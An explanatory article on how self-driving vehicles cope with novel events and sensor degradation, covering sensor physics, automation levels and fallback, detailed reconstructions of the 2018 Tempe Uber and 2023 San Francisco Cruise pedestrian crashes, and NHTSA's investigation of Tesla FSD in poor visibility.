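# Robustness of self-driving vehicles to novel events and sensor failures

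## How a driving system senses, decides and fails

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors, computers and software to steer, control its speed, and monitor and respond to its surroundings. Its robustness is its ability to keep doing this safely when conditions turn bad or, if it can't, to stop without hurting anyone. Conditions can turn bad because something happens on the road that the vehicle's developers never built or tested it for, or because a camera or another sensor delivers poor data or stops working.

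### From a stalled car to the brakes

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a car that has stalled in a motorway lane. During sensing, the vehicle's sensors turn the light, laser pulses and radio waves returning from the stalled car into an image, a cloud of points and a list of echoes. During detection, software marks a region of this data as an object and gives it a label ("car") and a confidence score. The software is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. At about this stage, most vehicles also combine data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

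Tracking links detections from successive moments into one object with a position and a speed, which here is zero. Prediction estimates where that object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that avoid it, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Some developers train one large network to do several of these jobs together.

Errors in one stage carry over to the next. If detection misses the stalled car, tracking has nothing to follow, and the planner will compute a smooth path straight through it. Weast (2020), an engineer at Intel, calls this a false negative in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*; a false positive is the detection of an object that is not there. Weast argues that a sensing error matters only if it changes what the vehicle ought to do, so missing an object 50 m off the side of the road is harmless.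 That seems right. Weast also treats false positives as mainly a matter of comfort if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But many drivers follow too closely, so needless hard braking on a fast road can cause a crash.

### What each sensor measures and what defeats it

A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels. It captures colour, lettering, lane lines and brake lights, so it is the best sensor for identifying objects. It does not measure distance, so software has to work that out from geometry, and it depends on external light. Low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate the pixels and erase that part of the image. Fog scatters light from objects away from the camera and stray light into it, until a car ahead and the background are the same grey. A raindrop or a splash of mud on the lens blocks part of the scene.

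Lidar sends out short infrared pulses and times their echoes. An echo from 100 m away arrives after about 0.67 millionths of a second. Many thousands of echoes make an accurate three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night, because lidar supplies its own light. Very dark surfaces absorb the pulse, and dirt or ice on the sensor's window blocks it. Fog scatters it. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* gives the size of fog droplets as 1 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre, which is larger than the wavelength of the light, and droplets of that size scatter it strongly. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, uses the standard formula, in which the returning intensity falls with distance r in proportion to e^(−2βr), where β measures the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. In two recordings of heavy fog,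 Lee found β to be about 0.21 to 0.22 per metre. At the lower value, fog alone cuts the echo from 10 m away to about 1.5% of its clear-air strength, and the echo from 20 m to about 0.02%.

Fog also produces its own echoes, which can look like objects. The effect varies by lidar model. In the outdoor trials of *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, one model began to register points in foggy air once visibility fell below 2,500 m and another below 800 m, while a third registered almost none.

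Radar sends out radio waves, in most new cars at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 4 mm. It measures distance from the echo's delay and speed from the echo's change in frequency. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the wavelength and hardly disturb the wave, but raindrops are closer to it in size and disturb it more. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) left sensors outdoors for two years, facing fixed targets up to 250 m away. In rain above 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the radar return from a target at 175 m fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power, and nearly disappeared. It took a while to recover after the rain had passed. That is about the heaviest rain Britain gets, so the result shows the limits of radar more than how it performs on an ordinary wet day.

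Radar's more common weakness is its low angular resolution. Its beam gets wider as the wavelength increases or the antenna shrinks. An antenna 8 cm across gives a beam of roughly 3 degrees, which is 5 m wide at 100 m, more than the width of a lane. At that distance, the radar struggles to tell a car stalled in the lane from one parked on the shoulder. The human body also reflects radar much less strongly than metal does. Waves that bounce off a barrier on their way arrive late and from the wrong direction, an effect called multipath, which makes the radar register a ghost object.

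Multipath also affects satellite positioning. A receiver times signals from at least four satellites and solves for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Since radio waves travel 30 cm in a billionth of a second, a signal that reflects off a building before reaching the antenna can shift the computed position by metres. Under a bridge or in a tunnel there may be no signal at all. Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, from which a computer calculates the change in position. Together with wheel-speed sensors, they allow dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position, speed, heading and elapsed time. Errors accumulate, so a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate 18 m out after one minute.

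### Novel events, degraded sensors and failed parts

A degraded sensor still delivers data, but of lower quality, while a failed sensor delivers no data or delivers wrong data because the device is faulty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidars and radars, such as dead pixels, laser diodes that lose power, worn scanning mechanisms and weakened radar amplifiers. A strong lidar beam can permanently burn a camera's pixels. Heat and vibration also shift sensors out of alignment, so that a working camera and a working lidar place the same car in different spots.

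These causes can look alike in the sensor data. A lidar cloud with too few distant points may mean fog, a dirty window or an ageing diode. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) states that there is no one-to-one mapping from symptoms to sources, so the data alone usually cannot identify the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. In fog the vehicle needs to slow down until the fog lifts, while a dirty window needs washing and an ageing diode needs a workshop.

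A novel event is a situation that was absent from, or very rare in, the data and scenarios developers used to build and test the system. It can cause a failure even when the sensor data are accurate. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, give the examples of an aeroplane landing on a highway and a bicycle falling off the vehicle ahead, and observe that such cases often come from an unusual twist in an otherwise ordinary scene. Even if every sensor captures the falling bicycle perfectly, the detector may miss it because the bicycles in its training examples stood upright on the road, or the prediction software may assume that it will travel along the lane as bicycles normally do.

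A hazard can arise even when every part works as designed, because the design cannot handle the situation. Engineers call this weakness a functional insufficiency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) has a standard for such weaknesses and a separate one for broken parts. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Replacing the camera with a new one of the same type would not prevent this. ISO calls the circumstance that exposes the weakness a triggering condition. In this example, it is the sign and the way it looked on that road. Fog around a working lidar is also a triggering condition, so the term covers much of what drivers would call a blinded sensor.

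This kind of harm often comes without warning, which makes it harder to notice than a dead camera. In Lee's fog trials, the detector sometimes missed the car ahead and sometimes mistook a clump of fog for an object, but its confidence scores looked normal throughout.

### Who takes over, and where the vehicle ends up

What happens next depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association.

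| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a human could manage | System | System |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a human must watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes. SAE International calls this partial driving automation and reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, but people commonly use that term for Level 2 as well. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) does the entire driving task within set conditions, with no human supervising. The level depends on the role the design assigns to the human, not on how well the system drives. A system that rarely errs is still Level 2 if its design requires a human to supervise it,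 and that human remains the driver even when asleep.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which a system is designed to drive. A developer might specify motorways in slow traffic and fair weather. The weather limit is hard to specify. Smith and colleagues investigated whether a given rain rate or visibility marks the point where a sensor becomes unreliable, and concluded that wet sensor windows, wet targets and patchy rain make any such threshold hard to defend.

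Fallback is what the system or a human does when the system can no longer drive normally. A Level 3 ADS that loses a radar prompts the person in the driving seat to take over and keeps driving, more slowly, for at least several seconds. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. Ideally, the vehicle stops on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Stopping in the current lane also qualifies, but how much risk that removes depends on the lane. If a failure disables the ADS itself, a separate vehicle function may brake the car to a stop in its path. For less serious problems, staff at a distance can provide remote assistance, guiding the vehicle without driving it directly. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant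 sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

Fallback depends on detecting the problem. SAE International lists two occasions for it, a system failure and an exit from the operational design domain. A strange object in front of a fully working vehicle on a sunny day is neither. ISO's wider definition includes the detection of a functional insufficiency, which covers this case in principle. But the vehicle must still detect its own error in interpreting the scene, using the same sensors and often the same software that produced the error.

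### How sensing range limits speed

A vehicle approaching the stalled car has a stopping distance of d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is deceleration. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², it travels 12.5 m before braking starts and 52 m while braking, about 65 m in total. A lidar or radar with a range of 200 m leaves ample margin on a clear day.

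If fog cuts the detection range to 40 m, solving the same equation for v shows that the vehicle can stop in time only from about 19 m/s (69 km/h) or less. If it stays at 25 m/s, it will hit the stalled car at about 17 m/s (62 km/h), even with full braking and no broken parts, because it is going too fast for its detection range.

The 40 m detection distance is realistic for heavy fog. Lee drove a lidar-equipped vehicle toward a stationary car on a closed track, and the detector first found the car at distances between 27 and 47 m. With the same reaction time and braking, a vehicle could stop within those distances from about 15 and 21 m/s. Lee proposes that vehicles continuously estimate their sensing range from the lidar's echoes off the fog and limit their speed to match. The estimates were off by 2 m on average, which at 40 m changes the safe speed by only half a metre per second. But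 fog density alone barely predicted the detection distance, and Lee needed three further measures of the lidar signal to reach that accuracy. The tests also used only one track and a target as large as a car, and a pedestrian in a dark coat might well be detected later. Grip matters at least as much as fog. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, a vehicle that detects an obstacle at 40 m can stop in time only if it is travelling at 14 m/s or less.

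### Kinds of evidence

Researchers and regulators learn about these failures in several ways, each of which misses something. A crash reconstruction can trace one chain of errors second by second, but it cannot show how common that chain is. Defect investigations find patterns across many vehicles, starting from reported incidents. Fleet statistics give rates, but measuring the rate of a rare failure takes an enormous amount of driving. Weast estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one dangerous sensing failure in ten million hours. At the 30 miles an hour that Weast assumed, the correct figure is 300 million, which is still hard to cover before a software update changes the system. Perception benchmarks degrade sensor data in controlled, repeatable steps, but most test only detection and not the braking that should follow. Simulation can follow an error through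 to a collision, though its accuracy depends on its models of fog, sensors and other drivers. Track experiments on vehicle control use real tyres, in situations that the experimenters chose beforehand. Engineering arguments can cover cases that nobody has observed, but they rely on assumptions that may be false, such as that two sensors will not fail together. Saffary and colleagues warn that crash records leave out dangers that have not yet caused a crash, and they used news stories and their own experience to fill the gaps. Their catalogue is still limited to dangers that someone has recorded or thought of.

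## Reconstructions of two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco

Many times a second, automated vehicles record what their sensors pick up and what their software computes from it. After a crash, investigators can use these records to trace an error from one stage of processing to the next, which they can rarely do with a human driver. Two of the most detailed public reconstructions concern pedestrians hit at night, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Investigators found no broken sensor in either case.

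### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself along a test route in Tempe at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a lidar, eight radars, cameras and an experimental ADS. One employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

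The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet (107 m) away, but Uber's software was flawed in how it predicted where objects would go.

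The software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a presumed goal, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). But whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history and treated the object as new.

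| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
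| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and until the last moment it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane from the side. Whenever it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a little history, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary again. A straight line through those positions would have led in front of the car.

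Uber had also made no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, so its software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could still predict such a person's path from their observed velocity, but only if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously. A stable, correct label might therefore have made up for the missing goal, but the woman never got one. Uber can't have thought such crossings unusual, since it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they saw them routinely.

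The lost time meant that the car had to brake much harder to avoid hitting the woman. At first detection, leaving out reaction time, it could have stopped before reaching her by slowing at less than 2 m/s², about as hard as a driver brakes for a red light. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it needed about 4 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision, it needed more than 8 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s².

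When a situation called for more than the cap allowed, the software paused for one second before acting, which Uber called action suppression. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert prompted them to do so. Uber added the pause because the experimental system raised false alarms, and it reasonably wanted to avoid needless hard braking on public roads. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. If braking could only reduce the speed of the impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

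Besides the pause, Uber had limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the pause, a car under this limit would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. Uber later removed the pause, quadrupled the build-up limit and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

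### The safeguards that were missing in Tempe

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Footage from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. A phone the operator had put there was streaming a television show. The last downward glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

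An attentive driver would probably have done better. The NTSB found that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time, even though the car was coming out of a bend and the driver might not have looked at her as early as the radar detected her. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

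Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects to that ranking, arguing that investigators with hindsight are too ready to blame the person closest to the accident. The objection has some force, and the NTSB's own findings support it. The NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation gets better. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the cars. The operator still had no excuse for watching television at 45 mph, but an employer that relies on one person to stay attentive for hours should expect lapses.

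Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. When it avoided her, it did not need to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

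Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better evidence because it used a real car of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through its revised software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind.

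The Tempe crash provides no evidence about how an ADS behaves after hitting someone. The system switched off when the operator put a hand on the steering wheel just before impact, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. In the San Francisco crash nobody was in the car, so the ADS was still driving after the impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars, carrying no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A woman on the far side stepped onto the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, waving at the oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's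 driver fled. The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. It redacted parts of Exponent's report and filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the most thorough independent analysis of them, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He merged the timelines from the two reports and read some of the speeds below from Exponent's graphs. Negative times are before the robotaxi touched the woman.

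| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | The software begins to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; last moment at which braking could avoid contact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a turn to the right |
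| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | not stated | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | not stated | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) during the drag. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise had recalibrated the right front camera that morning after the car requested it, and tests showed that this had solved the problem. The system registered no degraded state just before the crash.

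As in Tempe, the car worked as designed. Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency. That category seems right for most of the crash, although one contributing error was a wrong entry in a map.

### Why the software registered a side impact

When signals of contact passed a threshold, Cruise's software registered a collision and estimated its severity, based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. The severity determined the response. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side impact of the kind the software registered in the San Francisco crash, the car would move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of the way of traffic.

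The software was by then no longer classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect its response. In choosing a response, the software recognised only two groups, vehicles or other large objects and vulnerable road users or other small objects, and as a precaution it put anything unidentified in the second. It therefore put the woman in the correct group, but it was wrong about her position.

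To find the point of impact, the software used the woman's last tracked position. But she was lying close to the front of the car, where the bodywork blocked most of the lidars' view of her. They detected only one raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

Even after a side impact, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane between it and the kerb. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either error had been absent.

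Koopman's deeper explanation is that when the software's tracking of the woman broke down, it did not retain the fact that a person had just been there and must still be close by. It had tracked her for more than half a minute, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. The car braked for her only as an unidentified obstacle in its path, then moved off without accounting for where she was.

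This is close to what happened in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's earlier positions when it changed her label. In both crashes, the software lacked information it needed, even though the sensors had already collected it. Software that keeps such information and assumes every lost object is still nearby will brake for things that have gone or were never there. But a detection is reliable when the software has tracked a person for half a minute, and there is little risk in keeping a car stopped after it has just hit something.

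After the impact, the wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car finally stopped. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control system recorded an event because her body was resisting the car's motion. Despite these signals, the software continued to classify the collision as a side impact.

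A second misdiagnosis ended the drag. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the other three, so the monitoring software put the car into a degraded state and stopped it. Luu, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, records that the software had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, and that the car could otherwise have moved up to 100 feet. The sensor was working, and the wheel speeds differed because there was a person under the car. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but it took 3 seconds. Koopman points out that this fits a gradual slowdown better. Hard braking from 7.7 mph would have stopped the car in about half a second.

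The robotaxi was under full control throughout, so the separate problem of keeping a car stable after an impact played no part here. Once it had come to a standstill, it could have counted as having reached a minimal risk condition by the usual definition, but the harm came from its attempt to reach a better one.

Remote staff could have corrected the error if the car had waited for them. They connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman on the bonnet in a delayed video, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any detected collision, a car should stay put until remote staff have looked at the scene and the car has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. Waiting half a minute does almost no harm on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but the rule would be harder to defend on a fast road, where a stationary car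 is itself a hazard. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred pulling over largely because of earlier complaints about its stranded cars blocking traffic.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's document on the recall (NHTSA) quotes Cruise as stating that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. This claim, like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, concerns one known event.

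### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman disagrees with Cruise, based on Exponent's measurements.

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the car in time, allowing for the delay in the brakes. The car was then traveling at 18.4 mph and was 6.55 m from the point of contact. Koopman concludes that stopping was physically possible. It was only barely possible, because the woman landed in the lane at that moment, and a system that reacted only to her landing would have had to detect her and command the brakes instantly. The actual command came about half a second later and slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before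 impact. Braking sooner would have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

Koopman's case is stronger if the available time is measured from when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. That leaves about 2.1 seconds to react and still stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was then about 23 m from the point where it later struck her. Steady braking of only 1.3 m/s² would have stopped it within that distance, and 2 m/s² would have been enough even after a one-second delay. Exponent nevertheless states that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, unless the explanation is in the blacked-out pages.

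The software did not react because it did not check for collisions between other road users. Almost 5 seconds before the robotaxi reached the woman, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own, and neither entered the robotaxi's lane. Cruise staff argued that nobody could reasonably expect a pedestrian to flip over the neighbouring car and land in front of theirs. That is fair as far as the exact outcome goes, but a car can slow down when someone is hit a few feet away without predicting where the person will land.

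Exponent takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds as the typical time for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. With 2.1 seconds available, most drivers would have hit the woman, though an unusually quick one who saw the Nissan strike her might have stopped. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is therefore reasonably well supported, but it doesn't settle whether the robotaxi should have stopped, because a computer can respond much faster than a person.

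This is close to Koopman's complaint that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the robotaxi accelerates towards a woman on a crosswalk, the implied standard is a machine that predicts well enough to do so safely. When it fails to brake in time, the standard is a human driver's reaction time. When it fails to recognise the person under its wheels, the standard is an immature machine from which nobody could expect more. Companies usually argue for automated driving by saying that the machine senses more and reacts faster than a person, so it is reasonable to hold the machine to that standard.

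The robotaxi gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this acceleration may have broken California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk must slow down. The rule also permits "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so it is debatable whether the car broke it. The acceleration also lengthened the car's braking distance, which from 13.5 mph would have been little more than half what it was from 18.4 mph.

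There is no such dispute about what happened after the impact. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. That is a fair standard for a machine, but it describes an ideal human driver. The supervisor in Tempe was watching television, and the human driver in San Francisco hit a woman standing in front of the car and then drove away.

### From one crash to a rate

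Both reconstructions explain convincingly, step by step, how a working car came to hit or drag a person, and they point to specific repairs. The NTSB's evidence is more independent because the NTSB is a public investigator, although Uber supplied the driving data and ran the replay of its own software. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on information from Cruise and did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume that both of the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible.

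Quinn Emanuel's findings give some grounds for that caution. More than 100 Cruise employees knew by the morning after the crash, before the company briefed regulators, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff played or tried to play the full video in those briefings, often over a poor internet connection, but they did not mention the dragging in the first meetings with state and federal regulators. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive them. According to Luu, Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to the federal regulator after one day and after ten days, and included it only in the 30-day report. Crash statistics compiled from the earlier reports would have included a pedestrian collision but missed the dragging, which was the worst part. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

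How often such failures happen is unknown. Quinn Emanuel describes the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. With one event in five million miles, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. The count also ends with the crash that prompted it, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance. It includes pedestrian injuries of every kind, and it leaves out any cases where the software mistook the side of an impact without hurting anyone, of which there could be none or dozens.

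The Tempe reconstruction has the same gap. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Either the software usually coped with them despite its flaws, or the operators usually stepped in, and the reconstruction of one night cannot show which. The fleet's earlier record would not have helped much either, because it would have led a safety manager to worry about rear-end collisions. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle had run into the test car. The test cars themselves had struck only a bent post and, with the operator steering, a parked car.

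## Recurring failures in deployed fleets: investigations, recalls and a blackout

If one self-driving car misjudges an unusual scene, others running the same software will probably misjudge it too. Some other failures can only happen in a large fleet. For example, several hundred robotaxis can send more requests for guidance than the staff can answer. Most of the public evidence on both kinds of failure comes from regulators' files.

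In the United States, NHTSA keeps many of the records of recurring failures. Companies must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and ADSs to it. If NHTSA suspects a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and, if that supports the suspicion, an engineering analysis. A recall requires the company to repair every affected vehicle, usually by sending an update over a mobile connection when the fault is in software. NHTSA may later open a recall query to find out whether the repair worked. Because this process starts from reported incidents, it is better at revealing shared faults than at measuring how often they cause harm.

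### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also sent its cars software meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. By the time the evaluation ended on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed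 further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

These two errors tend to occur together because the software uses the same images to detect cars and to assess visibility. When low sun washes out part of an image, the car ahead disappears from it, and the software may have no other sign that anything is missing. Lee's lidar detector behaved in much the same way in fog, missing a car while its confidence scores looked normal.

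A late warning is of little use to the driver. Exponent put the typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds, so a car at 25 m/s travels 50 to 75 m before the brakes come on. Drivers are supposed to be watching the road, but a long stretch without warnings can lead them to think the system can see. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they needed to intervene.

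Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Three is probably toward the top of the plausible range, because Tesla said "affected" rather than "prevented" and a manufacturer has little reason to underrate its own repair.

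Tesla also claimed, in an earnings call in April 2025, that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the trouble its cameras have with glare. The phrase presumably means that the neural network works from the raw readings of the camera's pixels instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail that the processing throws away, but not detail from a pixel that the sun has already saturated. It would also do little about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. Nearly a year after the call, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the capability or which cars had it.

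The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Seven of the nine crashes came from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla, with none from owners' complaints to the regulator. The count also can't be converted into a crash rate, since nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or into a low sun.

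NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and on 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help in calculating the rate, and for the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving by camera alone. The title is suggestive, but the document's contents are not public.

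Two of NHTSA's less noticed requests to Tesla concern false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on drivers. It also asked for a list of changes made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, with any accompanying increase in missed hazards. Uber faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards in Tempe. A system that brakes or chimes too often in haze annoys drivers until they ignore its warnings or stop using it, but each change that reduces false alarms risks suppressing a necessary warning.

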